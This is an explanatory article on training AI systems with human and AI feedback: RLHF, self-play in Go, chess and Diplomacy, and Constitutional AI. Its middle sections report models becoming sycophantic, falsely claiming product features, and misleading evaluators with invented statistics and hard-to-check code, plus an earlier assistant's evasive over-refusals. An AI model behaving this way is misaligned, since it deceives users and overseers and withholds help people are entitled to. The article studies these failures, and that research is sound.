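# AI-generated feedback for training AI systems, and whether it can exceed human supervision

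## Training a model from human judgments, and where that stops

AI-generated feedback is any score, ranking, critique or correction that an AI system produces and developers use to train that system or another one. For early chatbots, paid raters read pairs of answers and marked the better one. Models now do much of this work. They rank answers, criticise code, check proofs, and write problems on which other models practise. This is appealing partly because it costs less. The larger question is whether AI feedback can avoid the limits of human feedback. Raters can only reward what they can recognise as good, so a model that learns from human ratings may stop improving, or get better at the wrong things, once its work becomes too hard for people to judge. AI feedback might get past that point, or it might have the same limit along with some new ones. Most AI feedback methods adapt the human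 procedure by replacing the human rater with a model, so the human procedure explains much of how they work.

### Policy, reward and training signal

A large language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes an answer by drawing one token after another. The model therefore gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. Researchers call a rule that does this a policy. A reward is a number attached to an answer, higher for better answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make high-scoring answers more probable. Reward is one kind of training signal, a term for anything that determines which outputs training makes more likely, including labels and comparisons.

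A short program can compute the reward for some tasks, but nobody knows how to write one that scores the tact of a condolence letter. One alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example letters and the policy is trained to imitate them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that good demonstrations are expensive and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct example to copy. They also point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits that difference.

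### RLHF step by step

The procedure usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. That model writes two answers, a and b, to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of such picks. Reinforcement learning runs through far more answers than any team of people could read, so the picks serve to train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, connects the numbers to the picks:

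P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores answer a at 1.2 and answer b at 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people would pick a 73% of the time. In training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual pick, which is 0.31 if the person picked a and 1.31 if the person picked b. An unexpected pick therefore shifts the scores more than an expected one. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73, because only the difference between scores matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo rating in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the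 other.

In the last step the reward model stands in for the rater, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy writes, and E the average over many prompts and answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)) over the new policy's own answers. It is zero when the new policy and the starting model agree, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the starting model would seldom have written. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model trained.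 Far outside that range the scores are unreliable, and hard optimisation finds bad answers that score well, a problem known as overoptimisation.

This maximisation has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as their starting point. In the notation above it reads

π*(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

So the best policy is the starting model with its answers reweighted. If the starting model writes a and b equally often, then with β = 1 the trained policy writes a about 2.7 times as often as b. With β = 0.2 the factor is e^5, or about 148. An answer that has zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution, but it shows roughly how a reward works, by selecting among things the model could already produce, however rarely.

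### Judging without being able to do

A joint team at OpenAI and DeepMind ran the 2017 experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, with no language tasks. A person watched two one- to two-second clips of the system's behaviour and said which came closer to the goal. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. A reward model learned from these choices while the policy was still training, and the system prioritised pairs of clips for which the predictions of several copies of the reward model differed. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because raters sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

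In the best-known result, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. The researchers, who gave the feedback for this task themselves, remark that it is unclear how to write a reward function for this behaviour by hand. They also could not have demonstrated it, at least not with a body like Hopper's, but being able to recognise a backflip was enough to train the robot.

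Training on human judgments sometimes worked better than training on a game's own score. In the racing game Enduro, a policy that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learned very little from the game's points. Raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their judgments did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score. The experiments also exposed a weakness that recurs in every later version of the method. When the team gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on forever.

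Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models that summarized Reddit posts, collecting about 65,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained by RLHF to those written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. The RLHF summaries were longer, which accounts for some of the advantage, but after a correction for length raters still preferred those of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time. This falls well short of superhuman writing, since the posters were writing quick summaries and were not professional editors. It does show that a model can produce better work than the human examples it started from, using feedback from people who only chose which summary was better.

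Both experiments rely on the fact that recognising a good result can take much less skill than producing it, so a judge who cannot do a task may still be able to teach it. Whether AI judges can work, including judges weaker than the models they grade, depends on how far this gap in skill extends.

Getting raters to agree with researchers took work in the summarisation project. An earlier team, which included several of the same people, had produced summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their raters, answering questions in a shared chat room and checking agreement throughout. In the end, raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Even with this careful management, roughly a quarter of the choices could have gone the other way. Few projects publish these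 figures. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most of the methods sections give no statistics on agreement between raters.

### When raters lean the same way

Random disagreement among raters does limited harm because errors in opposite directions cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a bias that most raters share remains. For example, Sharma and colleagues analysed a set of Anthropic's preference data and found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts this finding and the most public incident that followed, in which OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

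Shapira and colleagues explain how a slight preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the model. Their theorem holds that training increases a behaviour exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(r/β) among the starting model's answers. For example, suppose a user states something false, the starting model agrees in 30% of its answers, and agreeing answers earn 0.5 more reward than correcting ones. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing answer only 62% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 41% of the time. With β = 0.25, it agrees 76% of the time, well above the raters' 62%. The effect nearly vanishes if the starting model almost never agrees with falsehoods, because training then has few agreeing answers to reweight. In the researchers' computational experiments, reward gaps of this kind were common and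 predicted the direction in which behaviour drifted.

Training a model to please users can make its factual claims less reliable. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8b, a small model, before and after RLHF for user satisfaction. The model advised customers about products whose features only it could look up. When it had no information about the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the feature was missing or undesirable, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The probabilities it assigned to the facts, measured separately with multiple-choice questions, deteriorated much less than its statements. Training had therefore weakened the link between what the model represented as true and what it wrote. The experiment used one simulated marketplace and rewarded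 immediate satisfaction, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial assistants, though the direction of the change is what the theory predicts.

### Learning to convince the judge

In the marketplace, the customer could not check the claim. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test, in which the judges had the evidence, some time and a financial reason to be right. Researchers have widely cited it as proof that human supervision breaks down under ordinary training.

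The experiment distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person under time pressure thinks it is correct, and what automatic reward it receives during training. The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, and the model had to choose between two options and argue for its choice. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this task against a reward model fitted either to human verdicts on similar arguments ("task-specific") or to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases. The training reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people tend to check code with a couple of simple tests. Human evaluators then judged whether the outputs were correct. For the questions,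 35 experienced readers had three minutes each, and for the programs, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes each. They did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
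| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% on a two-way choice is worse than chance. Evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the outputs from after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so their effort had not dropped. Wen and colleagues report that arguments for wrong answers became consistent and included invented statistics or selective quotations. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and they often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. When the team trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's mistakes misled people far less often.

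The result has not held up well as a description of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, were building on the code when they found that the training software had cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. In 86–88% of the examples they checked, the remaining text did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the options and the argument, with none of the story. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model had no way to assess correctness, which left only persuasive style to reward. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model that could fit it, and let the model reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had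 stayed near 50% in the original setup.

The original authors reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. That would be more persuasive if the 2024 paper had mentioned it. But the critique is also incomplete, because the critics re-ran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They looked only briefly at the programming task, where they found that the software had also cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions. When they restored the truncation while keeping their other changes, the new model learned little beyond guessing, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The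 original effect thus depends on details of the model and prompt as well as on the missing passage.

So the error rates in the table are poor evidence about a competent RLHF pipeline, though somewhat better evidence about what happens when a judge cannot check the answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and their fix worked by giving the judge and the student the text they needed to find the right answer. That fix is unavailable when checking requires expertise that nobody has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) predicts that this will become normal, because solutions will be too technical, or span too many disciplines, for any one person to verify in full.

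### Four things "exceeding human supervision" can mean

Claims that AI feedback has overtaken human feedback are hard to compare, because writers use the same words for quite different achievements. At least four are worth keeping apart:

1. The feedback is cheaper and more plentiful than human ratings.
2. It is more accurate than a typical rater, meaning a paid person working under ordinary time limits.
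3. It is more accurate than the best human experts, even when they take all the time they want.
4. It can train a student that surpasses every human at the task.

AI feedback can easily be cheaper and more plentiful than human feedback, and feedback from reward models was both from the beginning. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. The greater volume doesn't make the scores right, since a reward model trained on raters' choices reproduces their shared errors at scale.

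Measuring a judge's accuracy requires an answer key, and the source of the key limits what a study can show. Experts can write a key to test typical raters. Wen and colleagues could count the mistakes of readers who had three minutes because QuALITY's key came from several readers with no time limit. But a key written by experts cannot show that a judge is better than experts, because whenever the judge is right and the experts are wrong, it counts as the judge's mistake. Evidence that a judge beats the best experts has to come from another source, such as a proof, an experiment or the result of a contest.

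A model can become superhuman at a task even if its judge is not. When success is easy to see, a judge of modest ability can keep rewarding the model as it finds better ways to succeed, just as people who could not have programmed a backflip were able to reward one. But a judge that beats every expert on a fixed set of answers may still train a model badly, because training searches for answers the judge gets wrong, and a fixed test set contains few of them.

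### A ladder of receding supervision

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) sorts training methods into five levels according to which parts of the process need continuing human effort. It covers the sources of the reward and of the tasks and environments in which the model practises.

| Level | Where the feedback or the tasks come from | What people still supply |
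|---|---|---|
| L0: per-instance human supervision | A human answer, preference or judgment for each training example | A new target for every example |
| L1: human-grounded evaluation | A reward model, written criteria or an AI judge that applies human standards to many outputs | The preferences and standards behind the evaluator |
| L2: reward beyond human evaluation | The model's own confidence, agreement among its answers, stored references, or results in an environment | Most of the tasks and environments |
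| L3: experience beyond human design | Tasks and environments that the system generates, finds or selects as it learns | Broad goals, constraints and starting conditions |
| L4: autonomous co-evolution | Feedback, tasks and policy that keep changing together | Intent, safety limits and independent oversight |

Standard RLHF spans L0 and L1 because the raters' choices supervise single examples and the reward model then reuses them. Mathematics problems with human-written answers belong at L0 even when a program marks them, because a person must write an answer for each new problem. The levels are harder to tell apart when a method automates one part and leaves another to people. Yang and colleagues describe L4 as an idealised loop.

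A higher level means less recurring human work, and the survey explicitly says that it does not measure capability or reliability. A high-level method can still give worse feedback than a tired human rater. For example, rewards based on a model's own confidence and rewards based on the result of a board game are both L2, but rewarding confidence can reinforce a mistake that runs through all of the model's answers, while the rules of the game determine who won.

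## Self-play in games

The rules of a board game determine who won, so a program can generate its own training signal by playing against a copy of itself, a method called self-play. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon reached master level this way in the early 1990s. TD-Gammon and most later self-play programs still relied on human knowledge, often hand-designed descriptions of the position. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that needed almost none. It started with random moves, used no human games, and within days was far stronger than the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

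### One round of training

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with parameters θ. It takes a board position and returns p, a probability for every possible move, and v, an estimate of the game's outcome for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The parameters start out random, so both outputs are initially uninformative.

Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play into the future, choosing at every step the move a with the highest value of

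Q(a) + k · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average of the network's estimates for the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. P(a) is the probability the network assigned to the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, "total visits" is the sum of N over all available moves, and k is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high probability but few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits accumulate. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it once, and the result is included in the averages of all the moves that led there. This procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search.

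Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%. The first simulations mostly follow A, but the positions after A turn out badly and those after B turn out well, so later simulations mostly follow B. If the search ends with 400 visits to A and 1,200 to B, the search probabilities, written π, are 25% and 75%. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks each move at random according to π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move.

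The program played both sides until both passed or the game reached 722 moves, and then a scoring rule determined the winner. Even in Go, the designers had to choose that rule. The scoring conventions people use give no definite result when play stops before the borders are settled, so the team used Tromp–Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position. They also let the program resign hopeless games to save computation, so its own estimate sometimes decided the result instead of the rules. To check these resignations, they played 10% of games to the end and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of the games the program would have resigned were winnable.

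Each position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the search probabilities π, and the outcome z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast. If the player won, the term is 2.25 for an estimate of −0.5 and 0.25 for an estimate of 0.5. The second term penalises the distance between the network's move probabilities and the search's. In the example it is −(0.25 · ln 0.8 + 0.75 · ln 0.2), or about 1.26, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.56 if the network also gave A 25% and B 75%. The last term discourages large parameters, so that the network doesn't just memorise its games.

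After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network and generated the next 25,000 self-play games.

### Why the teacher stays ahead of the student

The network can learn from π, even though the search uses only the rules and the same network, because the search does much more computation. The network produces p in one pass, whereas π reflects 1,600 simulations of what might follow. If a natural-looking move loses a group of stones ten moves later, the single pass will miss the problem, but the search will often find it. Training pushes the network to predict the search's result in one pass, and a search that uses the improved network then finds better moves.

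With five seconds of search per move, the final AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, its network simply played the move to which it assigned the highest probability, and its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo that defeated the European champion.

Search improves on the policy as long as the value estimates it averages are accurate enough, according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023). A randomly initialised network's estimates are not accurate enough, so the first useful information has to come from the results of finished games. The network learns to recognise positions that are nearly won, then positions that lead to those, and so on back towards the opening.

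Programs can also get better training targets without search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program that used no search during training. It learns a value for each move directly and shifts its play towards moves with higher values. After five months on seven graphics processors, it played at about the level of the original AlphaGo, well below AlphaGo Zero but remarkable for such modest hardware. Although only AlphaGo Zero used search during training, both programs started from scratch and learned from the results of games against themselves.

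The opponent also matters. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, and a label that is always −1 doesn't show which moves were better. A program playing a copy of itself wins about half the time, so the result depends on the moves. Its opponent improves as it does, so it can always learn something from the next game. Self-play improves the player but leaves the learning algorithm as people wrote it, which affects whether self-play counts as recursive self-improvement.

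### How strong the programs became

AlphaZero, the successor, applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It dropped the 55% test and played every game with the latest network. The first report, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), described 100-game matches at one minute per move, in which AlphaZero never lost to Stockfish, a champion chess program. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gave a fuller account, with longer matches and a time limit of three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. The table uses the later figures for AlphaZero.

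| Program and game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go, larger network | 40 days | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | 91.2% of games won |
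| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training | 61% of games won |

AlphaGo Zero outperformed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, and AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish after four hours. Much of this speed came from hardware. AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games, which would have taken a single chip about five years.

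A side experiment in the AlphaGo Zero work is better evidence about human supervision than the matches. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It remained better than the self-taught network at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations, which a judge scoring moves by their resemblance to expert play would have marked down.

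### Strong on average, weak in places

In theory, self-play should produce more than a high average result. In a balanced two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, some strategy at least breaks even in the long run against any opponent, and an idealised form of self-play converges to it. A program that had come close to that strategy should have no weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

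Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help.

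KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning these games at above 99% until shortly before it lost. It had learned to evaluate positions from the true results of an enormous number of games, so its training labels were free of any rater's bias or fatigue. Its estimates were still wrong in these games because the labels covered only positions that KataGo had reached when playing against itself.

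KataGo's developer responded by adding dangerous positions of this kind to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. After further training against the repaired network, the adversary's win rate was back to 47% at 4,096 steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then examined three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table gives the results of newly trained adversaries. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, where several of the team worked.

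| Defence | Search steps per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added training positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added training positions, December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added training positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network architecture, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

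Defending against a known adversary worked well and took little computation. None of the defences held against a new adversary, although some increased the computation needed to train one. In the alternating scheme, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a more efficient way of finding attacks might improve the defences.

Because the weakness survived a change of architecture, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes it. A program that plays only against itself may never leave the kinds of position it handles well, and may settle on a way of assessing groups of stones that fails in other positions. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and they leave open the possibility that the cause is deep learning in general. Other gaps fit the same pattern. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners learn early,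 only late in its training, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that another strong program, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled them.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) provides some evidence from outside Go. In its experiments, an adversary could remove some of the options available to self-play agents in seven small environments, several of them simplified forms of poker. Choosing which options to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random in a poker variant with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Longer training did not repair the agents. This test is harsher than the one KataGo faced, because it changes what the agent is allowed to do, whereas KataGo lost to ordinary legal moves.

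### When the other players are people

Self-play is guaranteed to find a safe strategy when two players have opposed interests. This guarantee does not hold when players gain from cooperating, because there may be many good ways to coordinate, each of which works only if everyone follows it. For example, driving on the left is as good as driving on the right, but a driver who has practised only with copies of himself has an even chance of picking the wrong side.

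Diplomacy is a hard test of self-play. Seven players compete for a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them together. A unit can support another player's attack, so alliances matter a great deal. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk and must infer one another's intentions from their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but in the full game its results depended on the other players. A single agent built on human data did extremely badly among six copies of DORA, and a single DORA underperformed among six agents built on human data. The rules and scoring were the same in both cases, but DORA had learned a consistent way of playing with others that differed from the human one.

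*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing the same failure in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's hand but their own and give each other limited hints. Agents trained by simple self-play did poorly with human or human-like partners. The paper adds that even infinite computation would not help. It gives the example of language, where agents that invented a code for talking to each other would almost certainly not arrive at English.

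Their own remedy brings human data back in. The agent, Diplodocus, plans its moves using the objective

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected result of playing policy π, and τ is a policy trained to imitate human games. The penalty has the same form as the one in RLHF and holds the agent near human habits, more tightly as λ grows. During planning the program treats the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, then plays with a low λ itself, so that it expects human conventions from others while looking for the best response to them. Starting from an imitation of human play and then continuing with ordinary self-play was not sufficient, because the policy drifted away from human conventions.

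In a 200-game Diplomacy tournament with 62 human participants, one bot played against six people in each game. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. So an agent can outplay the people whose games anchor it. The agent could determine who had won from the rules of Diplomacy, but it needed human games to predict what the other players were likely to do.

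### What games supply, and whether experience can replace it

Silver and colleagues wrote that the AlphaGo Zero method applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. Four properties of such games did most of the work:

- The rules are exact, so the program always knows which moves are legal and what position each one produces. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, weakens this requirement. As *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, it learned without being given the rules in advance, though it still learned from play in the real game.
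- Simulation costs almost nothing. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games, about 19 per second, and the search explored far more positions that never appeared on the board.
- The result is unambiguous. A program can determine it without taste or expertise, and no style of play can talk the scoring rule into a different verdict.
- The players' interests are strictly opposed, which makes a copy of the learner a useful opponent and removes the need for shared conventions. Self-play has also worked in six-player poker, where there are more than two sides but little reason to cooperate.

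Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue that human data is running out as a source of progress, and that rating ideas before anyone has tried them limits what a system can learn. They propose that agents instead act in the world over long periods and learn from measured consequences. For example, an agent helping someone get fitter might learn from their heart rate, sleep and steps, and use their feedback to adjust which measurements count.

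A reader's comment on *Planning in LLMs*, an essay comparing AlphaGo with language models, raises a problem for any such extension, though it was not written in reply to Silver and Sutton. AlphaZero improves by searching a perfect simulator of Go, so it can generate new data through computation alone. A language model that learns only from another model's feedback has no such simulator. It gains no information about the world that the other model lacked, and will probably exploit the other model's mistakes.

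Silver and Sutton partly answer this, because measurements from the world are new information. But these measurements come slowly. A person's fitness takes months to change, and AlphaGo Zero could have played hundreds of millions of games in that time. Silver and Sutton accept the delay and even suggest that it might slow runaway progress. The reward is a weaker part of their argument. Steps and heart rate are only proxies for health, and an agent can raise them without making anyone healthier, whereas winning is the entire goal in Go. Their argument is most convincing where a machine can check results quickly and exactly, as with formal proofs. Language models that set their own problems also do best in these areas.

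## AI judges in place of human raters

For tasks that no program can score, developers have used a language model in place of human raters. They show it a prompt and two answers, ask which answer is better, and use its choices much as RLHF uses human ones. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced it at the AI company Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, partly because an earlier assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. Crowdworkers had rewarded that assistant for evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". Nobody could read through and summarise the tens of thousands of ratings used to train it, so the team wanted to write down what they were asking for instead.

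### Constitutional AI, from prompt to label

The first stage starts with a model trained on human ratings only to be helpful. It receives a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and recommends an app. Given a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, the model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Given another instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble. The model revises four times in all, each time following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The team then fine-tunes a fresh pretrained model on the requests and their rewritten answers, adding ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

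Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful than the original responses. In large models, rewriting without a critique worked about as well. The researchers kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. Suppose answer A to the wifi question explains the privacy problem and suggests asking the neighbour for the password, while answer B only declines. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, both answers and one randomly chosen principle. One such principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The text ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers record the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as the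 next words. Dividing each probability by their sum gives the label, so 0.60 and 0.20 become 0.75 and 0.25.

A human pick would have told the reward model only that A won. With the AI label, the penalty in training is

−0.75 · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.25 · log σ(r(B) − r(A))

which is smallest when the reward model scores A about 1.1 higher than B, since σ(1.1) is about 0.75. The label therefore conveys how sure the judge was, and a near coin-flip hardly separates the two scores. These graded labels worked much better than plain ones and zeros. When the researchers let the feedback model reason in writing first, it committed itself to one option, the probabilities went to nearly 0 or 1, and the trained assistant gave more extreme answers. Squeezing the labels into the range from 40% to 60% gave the best results.

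The paper's abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight, but this is true only of harmlessness. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled ones for helpfulness. Crowdworkers also wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests, and a model wrote another 140,335 after seeing examples. The researchers wrote the worked examples that accompanied the principles, and wrote the principles themselves in what they call a fairly ad hoc way. Pretraining text is a less visible human input. A model can apply a phrase like "wise, ethical, polite and friendly" only because it has read a great deal of human writing that uses those words.

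Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness ratings, at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers told these evaluators to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. The human ratings used to train the other assistant came from a period when workers had no such instruction, so the evaluators penalized it for evasiveness that its raters had encouraged. This mismatch is also a good practical argument for the method, because an AI judge can apply new standards as soon as someone edits the principles, whereas humans have to rate responses again. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* confirms that the company used the method to train its assistant Claude.

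### AI labels against human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) made a cleaner comparison by training the same small model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, on either human or AI labels for the same pairs of answers. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The AI labels came from a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the large model first explained which answer was better. On all three tasks, the researchers measured its preference by the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2", the labels for the two answers. They did this with the answers in both orders and averaged the results, because the judge's preference depended partly on which answer came first.

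Human evaluators compared the trained models. In the table, the starting model is the student before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels vs starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels vs human labels | 50% | 52% |
| AI labels from a judge of the student's size vs starting model | 68% | not tested |
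| Direct scoring by a judge of the student's size vs starting model | 74% | 66% |

The differences between human and AI labels on these two tasks were not statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each answer separately and judged 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two kinds of label did no better than using human labels alone.

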